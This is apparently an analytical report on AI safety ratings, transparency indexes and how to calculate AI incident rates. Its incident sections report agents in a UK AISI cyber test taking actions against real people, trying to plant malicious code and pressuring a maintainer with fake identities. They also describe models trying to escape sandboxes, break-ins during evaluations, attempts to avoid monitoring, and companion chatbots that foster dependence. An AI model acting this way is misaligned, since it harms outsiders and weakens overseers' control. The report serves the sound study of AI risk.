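| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | One score, not used to assess risk | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral | No | No | No | No | No |

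Developers that test for the same risk can do very different amounts of work. To test GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI ran it 16 times on each of 15 simulated networks and had it search for unknown flaws in widely used software. US and British government evaluators and the testing firm Irregular also examined the model. OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical because it couldn't by itself build a complete working attack on a well-protected real target. For the same risk, xAI reported Grok 4.1's results on two existing benchmarks.

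Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests how well models find flaws in real open-source software. It presented the score as a measure of ability and drew no conclusion about risk, whereas Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the risk of Claude Opus 4.7.

Meta's tests seem to have affected what it released. Without safeguards, Muse Spark met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta added safeguards and then judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower". This is how a safety framework is supposed to work, although Meta made these judgements itself.

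Even the most thorough companies have problems with their tests. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of 35 hacking challenges at the first attempt, and Anthropic says the newest models have nearly exhausted tests of this type. When every strong model passes a test, the results no longer show which models are more dangerous.

No company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models in the index. In such a trial, one group attempts a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model's help, and another group attempts it without. Comparing the groups shows how much the model adds to what people can already do, which a question-and-answer test can't show. Anthropic had run such trials on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and a laboratory called Panoplia had tested whether models including Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with biological lab work. Those results are useful, but the models tested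 were weaker than the flagship models.

Among a wider group of companies, few publish risk tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked at what 13 developers disclosed about their flagship models. Twelve had published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and only IBM gave enough code and detail for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Developers have a commercial incentive to publish capability tests rather than risk tests, because good capability scores help sell a model and published risks can later be used in a lawsuit.

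### Who checks the tests?

A company that tests its own model decides which dangers to look for, how hard to look and when to stop. Outside evaluators can correct for that if they get enough access and are free to report what they find.

The reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. They credited OpenAI with the most varied outside testing but noted that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Payment doesn't necessarily bias a test, since companies also pay their financial auditors. The tester's freedom to publish unwelcome results matters more, and most companies disclose little about that. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 developers named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks, and Google, Meta, xAI and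 Alibaba were among those that did not.

Another weakness is timing, because an outside test that ends just before a model's public release comes too late to prevent control incidents during internal use. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the tests were finished only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, since the other companies may do no better.

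The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September could help, because someone who works inside the company can examine a model while staff are already using it, which a contractor hired for a week before launch can't do. The pledges came after the index closed, so no company got credit for them. They also don't resolve Krueger's concern that evaluators depend on the companies for access.

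Employees can report problems that outside testers never see, if they feel safe doing so. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind gave the institute policy details or had published related procedures, such as an anonymous hotline. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers lowered Meta's grade because the company was actively enforcing an agreement that bars a former insider from criticising it.

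### Safeguards in the product

The "current harms" area comes closest to measuring what happens to users. Reviewers looked at safety benchmark results, privacy protection, labels on AI-generated content, military use and how companies responded to serious incidents. They also looked at whether customers could remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- here and Meta a D-, although neither Chinese company has published a safety framework. A published framework is therefore a poor guide to how a company's products affect people. One reviewer called Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. An Alibaba system had also acted as an agent without permission, but reviewers thought the company had handled it properly. Reviewers criticized Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots.

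Benchmarks aren't a reliable guide either. OpenAI had some of the best benchmark results but received only a C overall in this area, partly because of the suicide of Adam Raine, whose family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. One reviewer compared passing the benchmarks to "basic functionality".

xAI's F has a more specific explanation, the sexualised images that Grok made for users of X. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers pointed to reports that Grok had mass-produced child sexual abuse material and that people had used it to "nudify" others, including minors.

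The case exposes a gap in how companies test for danger, because a company could pass every test in the table above and still release an image tool that undresses strangers in photographs. The safety results xAI published for Grok 4.1 cover weapons, hacking and deception. Testing whether an image tool will undress a stranger is much simpler. The company needs to decide what the product should refuse to make and check that it does refuse, which requires no forecast about future AI.

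The Grok images affect only one of the index's 37 indicators. But the reviewers chose their own weights, so they could let one very large failure pull down a whole grade, which would have been harder under a fixed formula. The drawback is that outsiders can't work out exactly how much the images lowered xAI's grade.

### How much do missing answers matter?

The institute sent each company a 35-question survey in April 2026. The five companies that answered all ranked above the four that didn't, with average scores of 1.83 and 0.58 respectively.

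There is only weak evidence that companies score well on the index mainly because they reply to its survey. Z.ai replied and Alibaba Cloud didn't, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Z.ai also got an F for governance, the area the survey covers most heavily, while Alibaba Cloud got a D-. Replying does count towards the score, but only as one of ten indicators in information sharing.

If xAI had answered the survey's 16 whistleblowing questions well enough to raise its governance grade from an F to a C, its overall score would also have risen. Governance is one of six equally weighted areas, so by a rough calculation the score would have gone from 0.65 to somewhere between 0.87 and 0.98. That could have lifted xAI from seventh place to fifth, but it would still have been far behind Meta. Missing answers can therefore change the order of the lower half of the table, but they don't explain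 the gap between the lower half and the top.

xAI's missing survey answers may have contributed to its fall from fourth place to seventh, since it had answered in earlier editions. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five companies also took part in the survey for the previous edition, which covered eight. But the survey alone can't explain xAI's fall, because the institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use in 2026, and the first of these counted against xAI because of Grok.

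Gaps in what companies publish are a more serious problem. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral got an F for risk assessment because they had published almost nothing to assess. They may test their models and keep the results private, or not test at all. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

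### The fall in transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is intended to measure disclosure, not safety. Its team, mainly from US universities, asks 100 questions about each developer and awards a point for each one if the company has published the required information. Thirty-four questions concern the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it and what the company does about the consequences. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then settled their differences and sent each company its draft score for comment.

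The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, scored from 26 to 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

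They conclude that transparency has deteriorated. That is partly true, but at least three other changes pushed the average down as well.

Roughly half of the 17-point fall in the index's average score came from adding new companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index in 2025, and all four scored well below the average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

The questions also changed between 2024 and 2025. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. It deliberately made several of those stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague list of what its model could do, while in 2025 it had to say which abilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company that published the same documents in both years could easily have lost points.

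The way the team gathered information also changed. The first edition, in 2023, relied entirely on public information, and the average score was 37. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports for the index, and many disclosed things they had never published before. In 2025 only seven did, and the team searched for public information on the other six. The high 2024 score therefore comes from the only year in which every company had volunteered to take part, and some of the fall in 2025 is due to the index again including companies that hadn't volunteered.

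At least part of the decline is real. The paper lists six companies whose scores fell between the two years: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. All six faced the new questions, so stricter marking alone can't explain why Meta lost nearly 15 times as many points as Amazon. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its 2025 score of 66 was one of the highest.

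The drop in participation from 14 companies to seven is perhaps the clearest sign of a change in attitude, because it doesn't depend on how answers are scored.

### Do the ratings agree?

Eight companies appear in both indexes. The table ranks them against one another, leaving out everyone else.

| Company | Safety rank, 2026 | Transparency rank, 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
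| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences in the table add up to 18, so for eight companies:

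1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × (8² − 1)) ≈ 0.79

That is fairly close agreement, but it supports either ranking less than it seems to. Both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company will score badly in both even if it is careful. The safety index also takes its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. So if all three put Anthropic first, that isn't equivalent to three independent inspections of the company.

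A developer can disclose a lot without doing well on safety. DeepSeek ranks ahead of Meta for transparency because it discloses a good deal about its model's design and the computing power behind it, but it scored zero on risk mitigations for the people and businesses that use its model. IBM's 95 points include credit for reporting how much water it used in training and what the model cost to build. This information is useful to the public, but a customer can learn very little from it about whether the model is safe.

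Disclosure still provides some evidence about safety. When a company publishes its test results, others can find mistakes in them, and a weak test is harder to hide than a missing one. But the "current harms" grades are more useful than the overall ranking for judging how a product behaves, and even these are based largely on benchmarks and publicly known incidents.

### What companies say in reply

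Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the safety index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The French company makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey but got no answer.

Tegmark's reply doesn't really address the objection. A developer can't stop someone from retraining a model they have already downloaded, so an indicator that rewards protection against this will count against open models, but it is only one of 37 indicators. A company that makes open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy and test for dangerous abilities before release. Testing arguably matters more for open models, because the company can't recall them afterwards. Z.ai, which also makes open models,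 scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

Some companies gave other reasons for declining to write a transparency report. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said it was too busy, and a third thought such transparency inappropriate for a company that sells mainly to businesses. The last objection is unconvincing, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

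The concern that disclosure could help attackers is more reasonable. Wan and colleagues accept that the trade-offs are real, but they ask only for a general account of how a company protects its model from theft. Eight of the 13 companies provided one, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

Companies could also object that the raters reward companies for agreeing with them. One indicator in the safety index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can run excellent tests and still oppose such a ban. The reviewers can give this indicator little weight, but a measure of safety practice would be better without it.

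The index may also be unfair to Chinese companies because they face binding rules and publish fewer voluntary promises. China requires security assessments for some AI services before launch and can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. To account for this, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each area. The reviewers were still unimpressed, and one described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity". The criticism seems fair for the most extreme risks, since the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address them. It is less fair for everyday harms, because a company that follows a strict law may protect its users as well as one that follows its own published policy.

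## How often do AI systems fail per use?

Calculating how often an AI system fails requires a count of failures and a measure of how much the system is used. Few organisations publish both, and grades for a company's safety practices don't show how often its systems fail. Some developers and government testers report failure rates from test runs. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, and Waymo publishes crashes per million miles for its robotaxis. Of these, only Waymo's figures measure how often a product is involved in harm in ordinary use.

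### Cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran a test 122 times with seven models, asking agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm.

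Ten of 122 runs is 8%, but this averages over very different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to its own Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
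| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The last column shows which underlying rates are plausible given each result and the small number of runs. Five models did not misbehave in 44 combined runs, but they could still do so in several percent of runs. The overall rate of 8% also depends on how often AISI used each model. Without Mythos 5, it would have been 1 run in 79, or about 1%.

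The intervals assume that the runs were independent, which isn't quite true. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run may have made another more likely. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are even less independent, and dividing 19 by 122 would give a fairly meaningless number.

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to hack something, given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake can't explain every case, since agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the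 behaviour is in other settings.

The result applies best to similar tests of the same models. Open internet access and disabled filters were common in such tests, so another laboratory testing Mythos 5 under those conditions in July had good reason to expect a failure within a few dozen runs.

### The choice of denominator

Anthropic found a much lower rate when it reviewed its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three break-ins that the company disclosed in July came from six of those runs. That is about 1 run in 23,500, and AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher.

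Much of that gap comes from what the two organisations counted. AISI included failed attempts and milder oversteps, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI also used one difficult task, while Anthropic's figure covers many tests. So the two rates don't show that Claude behaved better at Anthropic than at AISI.

Anthropic's July search had also missed some transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote. In August the company found another break-in, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same incidents again, and Anthropic reported no others as serious.

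| Material searched | Amount | Runs with break-ins | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber test runs with possible internet access | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts showing signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The rate falls by a factor of nearly 3,000 from the top row to the bottom, although the numerator barely changes. The bottom row is the least informative because many of its 481 million transcripts don't count as exposure to this kind of incident. They come from training or from tests unrelated to hacking, and a model with no internet connection can't break into a company. The rows also use different units, since a single run can produce several transcripts if an agent hands parts of its work to other agents.

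The top row is the most useful, but its rate covers only severe incidents, leaving out milder cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Anthropic later built a simulated hacking test, modelled on the real incidents, that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The same model can therefore have a rate of 80% in one test and a tiny fraction of 1% across a large collection of tests. The comparison between models is more useful than either percentage, because all three faced the same situation. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently when the target is real.

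Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both are good reasons to expect a lower rate in ordinary use, but neither measures it. Anthropic says it is an open research problem to build tests that represent how a model behaves once people are using it.

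### Rates in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. In the card's best-known result, the model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that these were adversarial experiments in which the model couldn't complete the task without leaving the sandbox.

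The 1.5% therefore measures only how often the model tries to cross a boundary when the only alternative is to fail. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet rarely puts it in that position. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), Anthropic rated all of these cases low in severity. The model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

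iXBT describes another simulated test from the same card with a very different result. The model received what looked like login details for a public software registry, and it took potentially harmful actions in about half the runs. In about a third of cases it suspected a test. Quoting 1.5% as the model's misbehaviour rate would be as wrong as quoting 50%.

A developer can use these rates to track its own models. If it runs the same test on each new model under the same conditions, a rise from 1.5% to 5% would be a warning that something has changed. Comparing developers would require them all to use the same test, with the same time limit, tools and definition of an escape attempt.

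### The report of "tens of thousands" of incidents

On 26 September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a restriction or trying to avoid monitoring. The number comes from unnamed sources, who said it could still grow.

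The total includes incidents from real use and from internal tests, including tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It covers both failed and successful attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Mills doesn't break the number down by company, severity or setting.

Mills also reports that companies such as Anthropic conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At that scale, even a low failure rate produces many failures. The table applies the two published rates and an illustrative rate of 0.1% to different numbers of runs.

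| Test runs | At 0.1% | At 1.5% (Opus 5.5 sandbox test) | At 8.2% (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 16,400 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 7,500 | 41,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 15,000 | 82,000 |
| 2 million | 2,000 | 30,000 | 164,000 |

Two million runs at 1.5% would produce 30,000 incidents, even if all of them were harmless oversteps in tests. The table shows that the reported total is plausible, but not how it came about, since neither published rate applies to all of a company's tests.

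Calculating a failure rate from the total number of incidents would also require knowing the number of runs. Twenty thousand incidents would be 6.7% of 300,000 runs but only 1% of 2 million. If some of the incidents came from ordinary use, the denominator would also have to include the tasks customers gave the models, and Mills gives no figure for those.

Mills writes that the number of incidents, in the tens of thousands, shows the problem to be "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew. The number suggests that companies have published only a small part of the incidents in their logs, but it is much weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four incidents as serious as a break-in, which is consistent with most incidents being minor, at least at Anthropic. Knowing how many of the tens of thousands reached an outsider would be more useful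 than a precise total.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which contains rare figures about ordinary use. It estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of a mental health crisis. The company said at the time that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

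| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

To get these estimates, OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to describe such conversations, then measured how often conversations fitting those descriptions occur in ChatGPT's traffic. It warned that because the conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the results considerably, and that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

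Rare cases are hard to count because even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 500 out of a million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. It would flag 750 users, or 0.075%, when the true figure is 0.05%, and two in five of those flagged would be false alarms. Clinicians can't entirely remove this uncertainty, since they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time when OpenAI had them judge whether model responses were acceptable.

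The figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT did anything wrong. Someone may have been planning suicide before opening ChatGPT, and ChatGPT may have responded well. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2023. A service with hundreds of millions of users would therefore receive many messages about suicide even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. The survey covers a full year and only the US, so it can't show whether ChatGPT users are at higher or lower risk than other people.

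Calculating an incident rate would require knowing the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT contributed to harm. OpenAI published a related measure, from a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million people would give about 108,000 failures a week, which is probably too high because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. A response that misses the company's standards also doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

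Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will appear in several weeks. The figures are most useful for planning. A company that knows about a million users a week may be at risk of suicide has a strong reason to test its responses carefully, whatever brought those users to the chatbot.

### Robotaxi crashes per million miles

Robotaxis come much closer to having a real incident rate. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, the most serious of them within days. A company can't withhold a crash that injured someone by calling it a research question.

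NHTSA's crash reports don't include total distance driven, and the agency warns that its crash totals aren't adjusted for it. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, publishes its mileage. Its cars record every mile, and miles are roughly comparable between robotaxis and human drivers. Police records and traffic surveys also provide a human crash rate for comparison, but nobody has a human rate for inventing legal citations or giving bad advice.

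*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2024) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the areas where Waymo operated.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% lower |

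The injury rate was based on only about four Waymo crashes (0.6 per million miles × 7.1 million miles ≈ 4). A follow-up study in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse. Because it covered eight times the distance, Waymo's advantage is much less likely to be due to chance.

Waymo employees wrote both studies, and the human benchmark involves choices that critics can reasonably question. NHTSA has estimated that roughly a third of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police. Waymo has to report even fairly minor collisions, so a raw comparison would be unfair to it. The usual correction is to raise the human crash rate by an estimated amount, but if that estimate is too high, Waymo looks safer than it is.

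The comparison also depends on which human drivers are in the benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without automatic braking. That average is sensible for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on its streets, but a sober, careful driver with a new car who is deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want a stricter benchmark. The human drivers' roads and weather also have to match the robotaxis', because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo did most of its early driving in cities with mild climates.

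Crash counts include collisions that a robotaxi did nothing to cause. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Insurance claims depend more on who was at fault, so they offer a partial check on crash data. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. This supports the crash data, although Waymo took part in that study too.

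There is much less evidence on deaths. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would prove little. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'. A major software update makes this harder, because the miles driven before it are weaker evidence about the new version.

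Waymo's crash rate can't be assumed to hold for another company's robotaxis, which use different sensors and software. It also misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. For example, Waymo's cars reportedly passed stopped school buses, which a collision rate would count only if a car hit something. To find out how often that happens, a regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered.

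## Are incidents rising with adoption?

The claim that AI incidents are rising can mean that more are reported, that more happen, or that more happen for a given amount of use. The evidence is strong for the first and fairly good for the second. Whether the third is true depends on how use is measured.

One equation connects the three claims:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

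If reports double, people may be using AI twice as much, each use may be twice as likely to end in harm, or journalists and database editors may be recording twice as large a share of incidents. We can't tell which from a database's incident count alone, because the count is the product of all three factors.

The AI Incident Database's annual count rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, after a 56.4% rise the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). These rates imply about 149 incidents in 2023 and about a 2.4-fold increase over two years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds a sharp increase in the OECD monitor. Its link to the monitor's data excludes hazards, so the increase isn't only due to more warnings and forecasts. But both databases depend on the press, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent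 sources would be.

### Incident growth compared with use

Reports rose 55%, so reported incidents per unit of use fell only if use grew by more than 55%. Dividing 1.55 by the growth factor for use gives the factor by which this rate changed. The table shows the result for three measures of use.

| Measure of use | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in use | Calculation | Reported incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
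| ChatGPT's weekly users (October) | 250 million | 800 million | 220% | 1.55 / 3.20 ≈ 0.48 | Down 52% |
| US firms using AI (autumn) | About 6% | About 10% | About 67% | 1.55 / 1.67 ≈ 0.93 | Down 7% |
| US adults using generative AI (August) | 44.6% | 54.6% | 22% | 1.55 / 1.22 ≈ 1.27 | Up 27% |

OpenAI announced the ChatGPT figures. The share of firms comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share of adults comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run among Americans aged 18 to 64.

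So whether the incident rate rose or fell depends on how adoption is measured. The rate halved if incidents are divided by the number of ChatGPT users, but rose by a quarter if they are divided by the share of adults.

The Census shares are rounded too coarsely to show whether the rate rose or fell. True values of 6.5% and 9.5% would mean that use grew by only 46% and the rate rose by 6%. The bureau also reworded its question in late 2025, which produced much higher shares, so newer figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. A comparison over two years gives nearly the same result. The Census share grew about 2.7-fold from 3.7% in September 2023, while incidents grew 2.4-fold, so the rate fell by about 10%.

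ChatGPT's user numbers probably overstate the growth in exposure, because they describe one very successful product and many incidents involve robotaxis, facial recognition or voice generators. The two surveys probably understate it, because they count a person or firm as a user once and miss any later increase in use.

Survey shares also can't exceed 100%. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 88% of organisations now use AI, so the share can grow by at most another 14% (100/88 ≈ 1.14), even if those organisations use AI ten times as much. The number of incidents divided by the share of adopters will therefore soon rise almost regardless of how safe the systems are.

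All three calculations assume that the databases recorded the same share of incidents in both years, but that share may have risen because press scrutiny of AI is growing. If it rose by 10%, incidents really grew by 41% (1.55/1.10), not 55%. If it rose by 27%, the apparent 27% increase per adult user would disappear. A rise that large can't be ruled out using any of the databases.

The claim that more incidents actually happen is subject to the same uncertainty, but it is better supported. For the real number to have stayed flat in 2025, the share of incidents that get recorded would have had to rise by the full 55%. Systems would also have had to become much safer. For example, with 3.2 times as many ChatGPT users, incidents involving ChatGPT would stay flat only if the rate per user fell by 69%. Better models could plausibly reduce invented facts that much, but a similar fall in fraud is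 much less plausible, because a more convincing voice generator is more useful to a fraudster.

### What companies report about themselves

A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey is a partial check because it doesn't rely on journalists. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. The number of incidents per affected organisation seems to have changed more.

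| Incidents in the year | Affected organisations, 2024 | Affected organisations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| Remainder | 28% | 21% |

Stanford HAI describes this as an increase in incidents, which is likely but depends on the remaining organisations in the last row. If they didn't know how many incidents they had, the average for the others rose from roughly 2.5 to 3.1, using the middle of each range. If they had about eight each, the average for all the organisations was 4.1 in both years.

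The survey's figure stayed flat at 8% while incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, but the two sources cover different things. A company knows when its own chatbot gives a customer false information, but it won't usually report that a criminal cloned a stranger's voice. Most incidents in the database now involve that kind of deliberate harm. The survey also leaves out China and relies on managers who may not hear about every failure.

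Managers have become less confident about handling incidents. The share who rated their organisation's response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share who said it needed improvement rose from 13% to 21%. This could mean that incidents became harder to deal with, or that companies with more experience judge themselves more strictly.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD divides incidents by AI news instead of AI use. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a January 2026 conference talk on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, reported that the number of incidents was rising while their rate per AI-related news event stayed stable. The monitor itself reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

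This share is a rough control for media attention. The OECD found that incident stories and other AI stories grew roughly together, which counts against the idea that the press has become especially interested in AI disasters. The finding is consistent with newspapers becoming more interested in AI in general, but also with real incidents and AI news both growing because more people use AI.

The share of AI news that covers incidents can't show how often AI systems fail, because it also depends on how much other AI news there is and whether editors still consider a type of failure newsworthy. The first case of a lawyer using a citation invented by AI made headlines around the world, but the thousandth may not get an article. The share would then fall even if AI systems failed just as often.

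The OECD's paper on 14 themes, published on 10 February 2026, also relies on shares of coverage, so it has similar limits. A theme can grow in absolute terms even as its share declines.

The monitor's total, including hazards, grew 28% from about 14,800 in May 2026 to about 18,900 in November. Some of that growth may come from the OECD relabelling older events.

### A changing mix of incidents

The overall incident rate is harder to interpret because the mix of incidents has changed a great deal. Malicious use has risen eightfold since 2022, while total incidents have risen roughly 3.5-fold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.55), based on Booth's estimate of about 50% growth a year from 2022 to 2024 and the 55% rise in 2025. Malicious use has therefore more than doubled its share of the total.

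Fraud and deepfakes make the usual measures of use a poor fit. A pensioner who has never opened a chatbot can lose her savings to a cloned voice, so the number of AI users says little about her exposure. A better denominator would be the number of calls and messages that people receive, or the number of criminals with access to the tools, though nobody has a good count of the latter. Each kind of incident needs its own measure:

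| Kind of incident | A more suitable measure of exposure |
|---|---|
| Scams with generated voices or video | Adults reachable by phone or social media |
| Harm from conversations with chatbots | Hours of conversation, separated by age |
| Errors in legal or medical documents | Documents prepared with AI |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Tasks, separated by what the agent can access |
| Robotaxi crashes | Miles driven |

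Harm from relationships with chatbots is another growing category, and these cases are particularly hard to count. Stanford HAI describes the INTIMA benchmark, which tested four models on 368 prompts like those people send to AI companions and checked whether each response encouraged the relationship or set limits. All four models encouraged the relationship more often than they set limits. The encouraging behavior included acting human, agreeing with users when the model shouldn't, and isolating users from other people.

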